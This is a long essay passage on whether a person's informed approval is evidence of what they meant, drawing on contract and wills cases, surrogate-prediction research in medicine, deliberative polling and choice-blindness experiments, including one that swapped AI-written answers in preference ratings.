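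Carlsmith accepts that the plausible versions of a person would agree about many things. For example, hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. He suggests treating these versions as advisers whom the actual person may listen to or ignore.

His argument is about values, and on the view he examines there is no independent truth for an idealization to get right. Requests are different if Maya meant something definite when she wrote. Someone who holds only that informed approval is good *evidence* of intent can test idealizations on cases where we know what people meant, and use the one that is right most often. Someone who believes in constitutive convergence can't do this, because on that view what Maya meant is simply whatever the correct idealization returns.

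### Letting the request choose

An obvious way to try to break the deadlock is to use Maya's own intent to select the idealization. She wanted to get to lunch, so the relevant facts are the ones about getting there, which don't include her sister's message. She can take them in within a minute and answer before the train leaves. This selects the idealization in which she learns only that the train is running, and its verdict matches what she meant.

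As a definition of what she meant, this is circular. It defines what she meant as whatever she would approve of under the idealization that fits what she meant. It would also confirm rival readings of the same request, because each reading determines the idealization used to test it. Suppose somebody claims that Maya meant to go only if she was welcome. On that reading the message is relevant, so the idealization should include it, and Maya turns down the seat, as the reading predicts.

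Using her informed approval to find out what she meant need not be circular, if the helper first identifies her purpose by other means. The assistant can learn her purpose from her words, her calendar and her past requests, and then use her informed approval to settle something she didn't foresee, such as a cancelled train. Fred's friend did the same once he knew about the diamond.

Maya could also choose the idealization herself. Yudkowsky wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated," and she might write, "If anything changes, do what I'd want, but don't go by what's in my messages." This isn't circular, because she has actually given an instruction, but the instruction also needs interpreting. Read literally, it covers a text from the railway saying that the train is cancelled, though she would presumably say she hadn't meant that. If what she meant by the instruction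 is also just what she would approve of when informed, the assistant needs another idealization to interpret it, and then another to interpret that one. The series ends only at something Maya meant without an idealization, and there is no such thing if constitutive convergence is true.

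## What courts and doctors find when they ask what someone would have wanted

Judges and doctors often have to say what somebody would have wanted before anyone agrees on the right idealization. English judges were doing this by 1889, when they decided a case about a ship called the *Moorcock*. Its owner had arranged to unload it at a jetty, and he sued the jetty's owners after the hull came down on a ridge in the riverbed at low tide and was damaged. The contract did not mention the riverbed, but the court held that the jetty's owners had still promised to take reasonable steps to find out its condition, though not that it would be safe. Lord Justice Bowen inferred this promise from the "presumed intention" of both sides, who as business people must have meant the arrangement to work.

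Imagining both sides fully informed would not have helped Bowen. If they had known about the ridge, the ship would presumably have unloaded somewhere else, and there would have been no contract to interpret. He had to consider only what they actually knew and ask whose job it was to check. Fred's request to insure his diamond was similar, because knowing that no theft would occur removed the reason for the insurance.

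### "Oh, of course!"

In 1933 Mr Shirlaw signed a contract to manage an iron-casting company, Southern Foundries, for ten years. Only a director could hold the job. Another firm then took the company over, changed its constitution to let the new owners remove directors, and removed him. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an "officious bystander" interrupting the original negotiations to suggest a clause forbidding such a removal. He thought both sides would have testily silenced him with "Oh, of course!" The Court of Appeal therefore treated the clause as part of the contract, and Shirlaw kept his £12,000 in damages.

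MacKinnon's story allows very little idealization. The bystander speaks while the parties are still negotiating, so they answer with the beliefs and aims they have at that point. He points out a missing clause but tells them nothing about the coming takeover. They reply at once, before reflection can change what they want, and both must give the same reply even though their interests conflict.

The wording of the reply matters too. "Of course" shows that they already took something for granted, while "Good idea, let's add that" would be a new agreement. Maya would say "of course" to a rule against paying for her train with her sister's card. If she said "Yes, let's!" to a weekend in Paris, her answer would fail the test even if she were delighted.

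MacKinnon claimed only that a judge who never implied a term unless it passed this test "could not be held to be wrong." So passing the test is strong evidence that the parties meant the term, but failing it is weaker evidence that they didn't. People can mean things that take them a minute to work out, and a bystander who demands an instant answer will miss those.

The test also depends on a judge to imagine the reply. One of MacKinnon's colleagues, Sir Wilfrid Greene, thought the parties had agreed to ten years subject to the company's powers under its constitution, in which case the company would hardly have said "of course." In the House of Lords, Lord Wright agreed that Shirlaw should win but saw no need to imply an extra term, because a promise to employ him for ten years already meant not removing him without good cause. The judges read the same contract, and none of them could check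 his answer against what the two sides would have said in 1933.

### The tenant who wanted a refund

The modern English approach comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015). Marks & Spencer rented several floors of a London building and could end the leases early on 24 January 2012. To do this for one typical floor, it had to be up to date with its rent, which was due quarterly in advance, and pay another £919,800 plus VAT. It paid a full quarter's rent in December and the further sum in January, and the lease ended. It then asked for about £200,000 back for the two months left in the quarter.

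The lease didn't mention a refund. The trial judge thought it contained an unstated promise to give one, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the landlords. Lord Neuberger admitted that the result was odd. If Marks & Spencer had paid the £919,800 before the December rent fell due, everybody would have known that the lease was ending, and the company would have owed only part of the quarter's rent. But expert solicitors had drafted a lease of about 70 pages with detailed rules about payments, and the law had long let landlords keep rent paid in advance. Neuberger would have needed a very clear case to conclude that the parties meant something different but hadn't written it down.

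He also said that a court should not add a term to a detailed commercial contract merely because it seems fair or because the parties would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it, although that hypothetical agreement is still necessary.

Neuberger relied on an earlier judgment by Sir Thomas Bingham that explains why. Contract disputes usually reach court after something has gone wrong, which tempts judges to write whatever clause now looks sensible. The parties may also have left the gap deliberately, perhaps because they expected to disagree and hoped the problem would never arise. Even if they would certainly have wanted some clause, they might have chosen any of several. Marks & Spencer's landlords, for example, might have agreed to refund the rent in return for a larger payment on leaving. Both sides could have been happy with that deal even though it was not part of what they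 meant by the lease they signed.

Neuberger then changed who answers the bystander. He said that a court asking what the parties would have agreed is concerned with "notional reasonable people" in their position when they made the contract, not strictly with the actual parties. A practical advantage is that a company can't escape an obvious obligation by insisting that it, unlike everyone else, would have said no. But the answer is now only indirect evidence of what the company had in mind, and poor evidence if the company was unusual.

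A speech on the UK Supreme Court's website illustrates the problem using an old contract for a harbour wall that was only half built six years later. A judge guided by commercial common sense would imagine parties who were fair-minded, took no bribes and had expert advisers. None of this was true of the real parties, so the judge might produce a better contract than the one they had made.

Neuberger saw no practical difference between what a reasonable reader would take a contract to mean and what the parties, acting reasonably, would agree to. That is plausible, because judges give the imagined reader and parties the same information and the same good sense. But it doesn't follow that what a real person meant matches what that person would approve of.

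English lawyers disagree about whether an implied term was in the contract all along. In a 2009 case, Lord Hoffmann held that implying a term only spells out what the contract means. Lord Neuberger replied that a court can't interpret words that aren't there, and that filling a gap needs stricter rules than interpreting existing words. McCunn (2016), in *Belize It or Not*, criticised Neuberger for separating the two tasks and for returning to the older tests. MacKinnon's bystander fits Hoffmann's description fairly well, since the parties think the clause is already in their agreement, while the refund fits Neuberger's because nobody can confidently say that Marks & Spencer's landlords had already agreed to it.

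### What Mrs Burke would have done

When people dispute a will after its maker's death, courts in New Jersey use a doctrine called *probable intent*. The courts try to do what the person would have done if they had foreseen the problem, judging from the whole will, the surrounding circumstances and "impulses which are common to human nature."

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *In Re the Estate of Burke* (1966) illustrates this. Elizabeth Burke, who died in 1924, left a 1916 will that divided most of her estate into three trusts, one for each of her children's families. One trust was to pay income to her dead son's widow for life, and the widow's children would then share the capital. But the widow died at 87, after all three of her children, none of whom left children. About $270,000 remained, and the will had no instructions for it.

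The trial judge found that nobody could tell what Mrs Burke would have wanted, so he applied the rules for people who die without a will, which would have sent part of the money outside the family. The Supreme Court was sure that she would have wanted the other two families to have it. Her will covered deaths in the usual order in great detail but said very little about deaths out of order, so the gap looked like an oversight. She had also given her son's widow income but no capital, and had kept the capital within the family until her grandchildren received it.

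To test this reading, the court imagined that the widow had already been childless in 1916. The judges thought it clear that Mrs Burke would then have left the money to her other two families. This counterfactual is modest, because it changes one fact about the family and keeps her purposes the same, and it is persuasive. But the trial judge found no answer in the same will and family history, and nobody could ask Mrs Burke which court was right.

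The Supreme Court conceded that there is sometimes no clear way to fill a gap. It described a widower who leaves half his estate to his two children and half to a charity. The children die in an accident, and he dies a day or two later without changing his will. Without further evidence, a court can't tell whether he would have wanted the charity to have everything or would have preferred other relatives.

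In *Engle v. Siegel* (1977), the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to divide the estates of Albert and Judith Siegel, who died with their two children after a hotel fire in Copenhagen. The couple had originally wanted to provide for each of their families. When their lawyer advised them to be more precise, they instead named their two mothers to share the estates if a disaster killed them both. Albert's mother died before he did, so Judith's mother claimed everything. The court gave Albert's side of the family his mother's share. It had evidence of the couple's purpose from before they chose the wording, so to decide what they would have wanted, it only had to apply that purpose to a death they hadn't planned for, that of Albert's mother. Of these cases, *Engle* gives the best reason to think that the hypothetical answer matches something people actually meant.

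*Matter of Estate of Branigan*, a 1992 decision by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, pushed the doctrine further. George Branigan made a careful will in 1982. Congress changed the tax on gifts to grandchildren in 1986 and again in November 1988, four months after he died. His executors asked the court for two changes to the will that would save tax. One would split a trust in two without affecting who received what. The other would give his sons more power over who inherited their shares, including the power to cut out their own children.

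The court allowed the split but refused the wider power, which closely matches the distinction between correcting a person's means and changing their ends. The will showed that Branigan had planned around taxes, so the court could treat the split as a better way to do what he already intended. But he had also written that his sons should "under no circumstances" use their power for their own benefit, so the wider power would have contradicted his intent however much tax it saved.

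Justice Clifford dissented, writing that Branigan had "no intent whatsoever in respect of the generation-skipping tax" and that the will contained no ambiguity for the court to resolve. He was surely right that Branigan had no thoughts about a rule that Congress passed after his death. But a purpose can cover cases a person never considered, as Fred's wish for a diamond covered box B. The majority's argument is weaker where it relies on the assumption that most people want to save tax. That is probably true, but the court could have assumed the same about a man who didn't mind paying.

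### What Congress would have passed

When an American court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it has to decide whether the rest can stand, a question lawyers call *severability*. Under the traditional test, courts asked whether Congress would have enacted the rest without the invalid part.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barr, Attorney General, et al. v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc* (2020) dealt with a 1991 law that banned almost all automated calls to mobile phones. In 2015 Congress made an exception for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political groups that wanted to make their own automated calls argued that the exception favoured one kind of speech over another, and asked the court to strike down the whole ban. Six justices found the exception unconstitutional, but seven voted to remove only the exception and keep the ban, so the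 groups still couldn't make the calls.

Justice Kavanaugh called the traditional test "an analytical dead end" in a part of his opinion that only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito joined. He wrote that courts "are not well equipped to imaginatively reconstruct a prior Congress's hypothetical intent." They often can't know what both Houses and the President would have wanted if they had learned that a court would later reject one provision.

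The legislators who pass a statute may also have different reasons for voting for it, and later Congresses may amend it. Kavanaugh pointed out that the faulty exception came from a 2015 budget act, so a court with broad powers to strike down related provisions would have to choose between parts of that act and parts of the 1991 one. In *Barr*, it was easy to tell what the 1991 Congress would have wanted, because it had passed the ban without the exception, and the ban worked for more than 20 years. It is harder to tell what the 2015 Congress would have wanted, since it never voted on whether to keep the ban if the exception failed.

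Kavanaugh's solution was to rely less on the counterfactual. If Congress has written a severability clause, courts should normally follow it. Otherwise they should presume that the rest of the law survives if it can operate on its own. The statute in *Barr* had contained such a clause since 1934. Kavanaugh claimed that a clause of this kind "leaves no doubt about what the enacting Congress wanted." That overstates the case, since nobody in Congress in 1934 had a view about automated calls to mobile phones. But Congress had at least given an instruction, much as Maya could tell her assistant in advance what to do if her plans fell through. The presumption, by contrast, gives courts a predictable default but hardly any evidence of what a particular Congress had in mind.

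### How often families guess right

Courts almost never learn whether they guessed correctly what someone would have wanted, though medical researchers can do a little better. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates *substituted judgment*, or deciding as the patient would have decided, into a factual question about what the patient would choose and a moral claim that the surrogate should choose it. Under the alternative standard, *best interests*, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient's overall well-being.

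To test answers to the factual question, researchers usually ask people who can still decide for themselves which treatments they would want in an imagined situation, such as being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine. A relative separately predicts their answer. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Over 90 per cent of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain the patient's life.

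The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference either.

How good is 68 per cent? *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, but tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions would give 50 per cent. Suppose surrogates know the answer in a share *k* of cases and toss a coin in the others. Then

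*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.68

and *k* is 0.36, so they would know the answer in a little over a third of cases. Even this may flatter them. If 68 per cent of patients happened to refuse the treatment, a stranger who always predicted a refusal would score just as well as a devoted husband.

Surrogates make these errors partly because they find it hard to set aside their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they themselves would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's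 wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Other surrogates may not be trying to work out what the patient would want. In one survey, mainly of white, educated American women, 78 per cent gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

*I Wish I Knew* describes evidence that talking with patients beforehand mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know." These conversations may therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. Specific instructions may help more, since another systematic review found that family members predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment.

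All these studies compare a prediction with what a patient *says* about an imagined illness, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want. The patient is guessing too. Research that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites found that most people's preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30 per cent of patients change theirs unpredictably. As a rough illustration, suppose that a surrogate matches today's yes-or-no answer 68 per cent of the time, and that the answer later flips in 30 per cent of cases, whether or not the surrogate was right. The surrogate would then match the later answer with probability

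0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.57

or 57 per cent, not far above a coin toss.

These figures measure how well one person can predict another. They are discouraging for families and matter to anyone who hopes to use informed approval as a sign of intent, but they don't show that informed approval differs from actual intent. The patients usually hadn't made a request that a surrogate could misread. The closest thing to such a request is an advance directive, in which people write down the treatment they want in case they lose the ability to decide. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and those who do often leave out the situation that arises.

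Poor predictions do not refute the moral claim either. Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, examined three objections based on empirical research and concluded that none is a reason to abandon the standard. A surrogate who often predicts wrongly may still be trying to answer the right question, but if the errors are frequent enough, it makes sense to ask whether another person or method would be more accurate.

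### Predicting patients from data

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the *Patient Preference Predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would choose in various scenarios. A model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would probably choose.

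Critics object that this would treat the patient as an average of other people. A model might correctly predict that a 70-year-old widower would refuse a ventilator, based on what most people like him would choose, without any information about his own reasons. The objection is about respect as much as accuracy, since a prediction can be right for reasons unrelated to the patient's own values.

A newer proposal, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4), would train a language model on material from the patient's own life. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, its proposers answer their critics and compare the P4 to a "digital psychological twin." They accept that some of the criticisms have weight but deny that these are reasons not to build a P4. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the design and recommends a different AI tool.

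This debate is ahead of the evidence. The P4's proposers still describe it as "envisioned." *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI may prove more reliable than surrogates overall, but adds that research has yet to show whether it predicts patients' preferences more or less accurately. The 68 per cent figure is therefore a benchmark for these systems to beat. To show that one had, researchers would have to test it on choices it hadn't seen, preferably made by the same patients whose preferences the surrogates predicted.

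The choice of training data creates another difficulty. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) discusses systems that would learn from health records, past treatment choices, recorded conversations and wearable devices. It notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on those records might predict that a Black patient wanted resuscitation. But the lack of an order wouldn't show whether he wanted it or just didn't trust the doctor who raised the subject. If the reason was distrust, he might choose differently with a doctor he trusted.

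### When the right answer counts for less

Brudney argues that even if a predictor were 100 per cent accurate, doctors would still have to decide how much its answers mattered. According to an editorial by Moore and colleagues on his 2025 article, he calls "What would this patient choose?" the Hypothetical Question and thinks the weight of the answer depends on four things: how coherent the patient's values are over time, how well they fit together at present, how far the patient has reflected on and endorsed them, and how committed the patient is to them.

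The devout Jehovah's Witness scores highly on all four and the recent convert does not, although nobody doubts that both would refuse a transfusion. Brudney thinks it is a mistake to treat the devout man as the model for everyone and assume that knowing what a patient would have wanted always settles what to do. He suspects that clinicians sometimes make this mistake because a single decisive question is convenient.

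The editorial describes the replies as deeply ambivalent. Some commentators insisted even more strongly on finding out what the patient would have wanted and doing it. Sulmasy and Snyder criticised this attitude as false accuracy and false certainty. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten pointed out that even a surrogate who knows a patient's values may struggle to turn them into a decision. Knowing that "she loved her independence," for example, doesn't settle whether she would accept three weeks on a ventilator for an even chance of going home. In the editors' view, only Lantos fully faced the possibility that some uncertainty will remain however well people communicate their wishes beforehand.

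Moore and colleagues are sympathetic to Brudney but wonder whether the Hypothetical Question might be worth asking even if nobody can answer it accurately, because there may be moral value in a family and its doctors struggling with it together. If so, that is a good reason to keep asking it, but it doesn't make the family's answer better evidence of what the patient wanted.

Brudney's proposal makes most sense for patients who can't speak for themselves, when others can only predict what they would want. It would be a poor way to treat actual requests. If the recent convert is awake, understands the risk and tells his doctor that he doesn't want blood, he means it, even if he has tried several religions before.

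## Experiments that inform people and ask again, or show them a choice they did not make

Families and doctors have to guess what a patient would say, but an experimenter can sometimes find out by giving people information and asking them again. This tests whether information changes what they want. Other experimenters have given people something they didn't choose to see whether they minded, which tests whether people will approve of something they never intended.

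### Informing patients

Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or websites that describe the options for a medical decision and help people think about which features matter most to them (Cochrane, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*). To test an aid, researchers randomly give it to some patients and usual care, which may include some general information, to others. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 of these trials, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, including heart treatment, cancer screening and joint replacement.

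Patients given a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than patients given usual care, and were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values (plausible range 1.44 to 2.13). The 1.75 estimate comes from 21 trials with 9,377 participants, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in it. If 30 in 100 patients made a matching choice under usual care, about 52 in 100 would with an aid.

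The match with stated values is the closest this research comes to measuring whether information corrected people's means or changed their ends. Suppose Anna asks for a new knee because she wants to go hiking with her daughter next month. The decision aid tells her that recovery takes longer than that, so she postpones the operation. Ben asks for a new knee because he wants to be rid of the pain. While answering the aid's questions about what matters to him, he comes to care more about avoiding surgery, and he cancels. If asked, Anna would say that a later date is what she meant, and Ben would say that he has changed his mind. But both now choose in line with the values they state, so both count as a match.

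Patients with a decision aid were less undecided about their personal values, by 7.86 points on average. They may have discovered values they already had, or formed new ones while filling in the answers. To tell which, a trial would have to record their values both before and after they saw the aid.

The match can also improve without anybody choosing differently. If a trial counts a choice as informed only when the patient knows enough about it, a patient who learns the facts and keeps the same treatment moves from "no match" to "match." Even so, the result is roughly what we would expect from Fred's diamond. Uninformed people often choose something that doesn't fit their stated values, and a modest amount of information brings their choices closer to those values.

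Patients' later feelings are a poorer guide to what they wanted. The aids probably made choices fit patients' values much more often, but the reviewers found no difference in regret between patients who had an aid and those who didn't. They were highly confident in the regret result, which came from 22 trials with 3,707 participants. The two results may differ partly because they come from some different trials, or because few patients in either group had much to regret. But if people are about equally content with a treatment that fits their values and one that doesn't, their contentment is weak evidence of what they wanted. NZ Doctor notes that no trial measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, which would have been another way to check.

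### Informing voters

In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a sample of citizens for their opinions, bring them together to learn about the issues and discuss them, and then ask again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, analysed America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters from around the United States for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions before and after without attending, so the researchers could subtract any change caused by the week's news. According to Participedia, the organisers selected both groups using the same kind of stratified sampling.

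The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that people at these events come to understand the other side's arguments and revise their opinions, "in many cases, dramatically." Their reasons may be like Anna's or like Ben's. Suppose a voter who wants poor families to have more money stops supporting a higher minimum wage because she becomes convinced that it would cost those families jobs. She has the same purpose but now favors a different means. Another voter drops her support because she spends the weekend next to a café owner and comes to care more about small businesses. The questionnaire records the same change of opinion for both.

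Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can deliberation have lasting effects*, report that about a year later, the people who had attended still differed significantly from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. They attribute this to greater political engagement. If they are right, the weekend changed how much people cared about politics as well as what they knew, which makes their later opinions less like corrected versions of the earlier ones. The effects could have lasted whether they came from corrected beliefs or new goals, so their duration doesn't settle which it was.

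During the weekend, people also met strangers, argued with them and perhaps came to like some of them. A control group that stays at home can't show whether these experiences or the facts mattered. Researchers have since repeated the format with follow-up surveys. In *Scaling dialogue for democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed a larger experiment to the midterm elections a year later. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu studied more than 400 young people after an event in July 2024. Isolating the effect of the facts would require a third group that read the same material alone.

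Some political scientists have estimated informed opinion without giving anyone new information. In 1996, Larry Bartels did this for votes in American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus did it for opinions about policy. They call the results *enlightened preferences*. They compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are alike in other measured ways, and assume that the poorly informed would think like their counterparts if they knew more. For example, if 60 per cent of well-informed retired teachers support a tax and only 45 per cent of poorly informed retired teachers do, they would attribute the gap of 15 percentage points to information.

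This is weaker evidence than a deliberative poll, because nobody learns anything. People who follow politics closely may do so because they already care about different things from people who don't, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that the survey measured. The method also estimates what a group of similar people would think, so it can't show whether a particular teacher would correct a mistake or acquire a new aim.

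### The card trick

Patients and voters in these studies give opinions about options that somebody puts in front of them, and the researchers have little independent record of what they were trying to get. Experiments on *choice blindness* do have one, because the participant points at it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used the following procedure:

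1. The experimenter holds up two cards, each showing a woman's face, and asks the participant which face is more attractive. Behind each card is a hidden one with the opposite face.
2. The participant points to one of the faces.
3. The experimenter lowers the cards and slides the hidden one across the table, using a sleeve to cover the card that the participant saw. The participant now has the face they rejected.
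4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they chose it.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and the experimenters swapped three of them. They excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because it was performed clumsily. The others noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Later interviews gave them several chances to say that something had been odd, but the total still came to no more than 26 per cent. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a swap.

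Independent raters found that people explained why they had chosen the swapped-in faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they did for the faces they had actually chosen. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, while others seemed to be describing the face they had chosen. For example, one participant praised a solemn face for smiling.

These people approved of something they had not intended, but they were not fully informed. They falsely believed they had chosen the face in their hand, and if they had known about the swap they might have asked for the other one back. The experiment is therefore a less clear counterexample to convergence than Maya's weekend in Paris, which she would enjoy even if she knew exactly how it came about. It is a bigger problem for a helper who shows people a result, asks whether it is what they wanted and trusts the answer. Asking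 Maya "Is this what you asked for?" seemed to separate what she meant from what merely pleased her, but the question works only if she remembers what she meant.

### When the wrong answer becomes the person's own

Most people care little about strangers' faces, so researchers tried the same trick on political views. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people during a Swedish general election campaign how they intended to vote, then surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers changed the answers by sleight of hand to fit the opposite camp. They asked people to explain the altered answers, added up the score and asked again about their vote. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and the manipulation shifted their voting intentions.

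In Argentina, by contrast, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions when they tested political statements in person and online (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). People were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't notice the change. So some of the original opinion seems to survive, and we can't assume that one survey with altered answers will change how people vote everywhere.

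Attitudes to particular issues may be easier to change. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 participants, in which false beliefs about their own earlier opinions led people to make lasting changes to those opinions. In a related experiment with two sessions about a week apart, the change persisted into the second session and was greatest among people who had been free to explain at length answers they had not given. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a milder effect, in which false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a while. The paper attributes this to people inferring what they think from their own survey answers.

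A defender of convergence will find these changes harder to explain away than the card trick. Suppose a woman opposes a tax, sees a form on which she apparently supported it, and argues herself into supporting it. A week later she may know all about the tax and sincerely approve of it. Her only false belief is about something she once wrote. If she were fully informed about the tax, she would still hold her new opinion. If she were also told that the form had been altered, she might return to her old opinion, or she might not, if she now finds her own arguments convincing.

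People's liking for a thing also depends on whether they think they chose it. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan led participants to believe that they were choosing between options they could perceive only subliminally. The choices were in fact arbitrary, but participants still rated the "chosen" options more highly afterwards. They did not do so when they believed that a computer had made the choice. Something similar may happen with AI companions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that getting the partner they had asked for affected how people rated an AI's empathy, although the AI's replies were no more empathic. If approval comes partly from believing that one intended a result, a helper can raise it by telling people that the result is what they asked for.

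### The trick with AI-written text

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on the kind of task that AI companies pay people to do. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of answers written by an AI system and picked the better answer in each. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice.

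Participants detected 18 of 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had chosen an answer that reasonably explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by connecting the name with Venus. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer "is a planet," and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu also sorted the reasons by which answer they fitted. In 42 cases people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer, and in 71 cases the reasons were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it." In another 69 cases, or 34.5 per cent, people did not object to the swapped answer but gave reasons that fitted the one they had originally chosen. In those cases, their explanations were better evidence of what they had chosen than their acceptance of the swapped answer.

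The study is limited because language models did most of the sorting, though Wu checked the first round by hand, and because participants could no longer see the other answer when they explained themselves. Many rating systems keep both answers visible, which would probably make a swap easier to spot.

### Did people really fail to notice?

Lack of time and failure to look at the faces can explain only part of why participants missed the swaps. In a pilot study, Johansson and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 people and found that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet detected only 37 per cent of swaps. In the card version, participants who could take as long as they liked did somewhat better than those who had two or five seconds, but still missed most swaps.

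A more serious worry is that people may play along out of politeness, because it is awkward to tell a researcher that he has handed over the wrong card. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the participants had ruled this out. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly and found that participants often did play along.

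In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They identified 84 per cent. They picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it. Many explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown.

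The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original, and 23 people. They reported 60 per cent of swaps at the time and afterwards identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. They also forgot nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so some of the failures to identify swaps afterwards reflect poor memory for strangers' faces. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never reported or identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed, though another research team had read similar pupil data as a sign of mental effort without awareness.

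Computer tasks may encourage people to blame a slip of the finger, which they can't do when they point at a card. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to the card trick. Still, given those results, it would be unwise to describe everyone who accepted a swapped face as blind to their own choice.

This matters less for approval than it does for self-knowledge. Whether a person fails to notice the wrong picture or notices it and politely defends it, the helper hears approval of something that the person never chose. One way to measure the damage is to ask how much more likely people are to accept an item that they chose than one that they didn't. If they always accept their own choices, the ratio is

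1 / (1 − share of swaps reported)

Real people sometimes also object to their own choices, so the true ratio is lower. A ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance is no evidence.

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Swaps reported at the time | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | AI-written answers | 9% | 1.1 |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 13% | 1.1 |
| Hall and colleagues | Political survey answers | 22% at most | 1.3 |
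| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% | 2.3 |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 60% | 2.5 |

People gave more informed answers on the sheet they filled in after learning about the trick. With colour photographs, they wrongly marked only about 3 per cent of the unswapped pairs and failed to mark about 16 per cent of the swapped ones. They were therefore about six times (0.97 / 0.16) as likely to leave a pair unmarked if it was genuine as if it was swapped. Telling people what might have gone wrong, and making it easy for them to say so, made their answers a much better sign of what they had chosen. With faces the same ratio was only 1.6, since information about the trick can't restore a lost memory.

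### Whether it matters to them

Choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences, and people might notice more swaps if they cared about the choice. The evidence on this is mixed. The British Psychological Society reports that in an experiment with jams and teas, giving some participants a reason to care about their choice made no difference to how often they noticed a swap. Grassi and colleagues told about half of the people in their photograph experiment that correct answers would improve their chances in a raffle for 50-euro coupons. That made no clear difference either, but both groups already said they were highly motivated, so the raffle may not have increased their motivation much.

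Familiarity and strong opinions seem to matter more than prizes in whether people notice a change. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of swaps. In another, adults detected nearly every change to their answers about whether they had done things such as cheating in an exam. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* used a survey that altered people's answers to moral questions. According to Wu's summary, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time.

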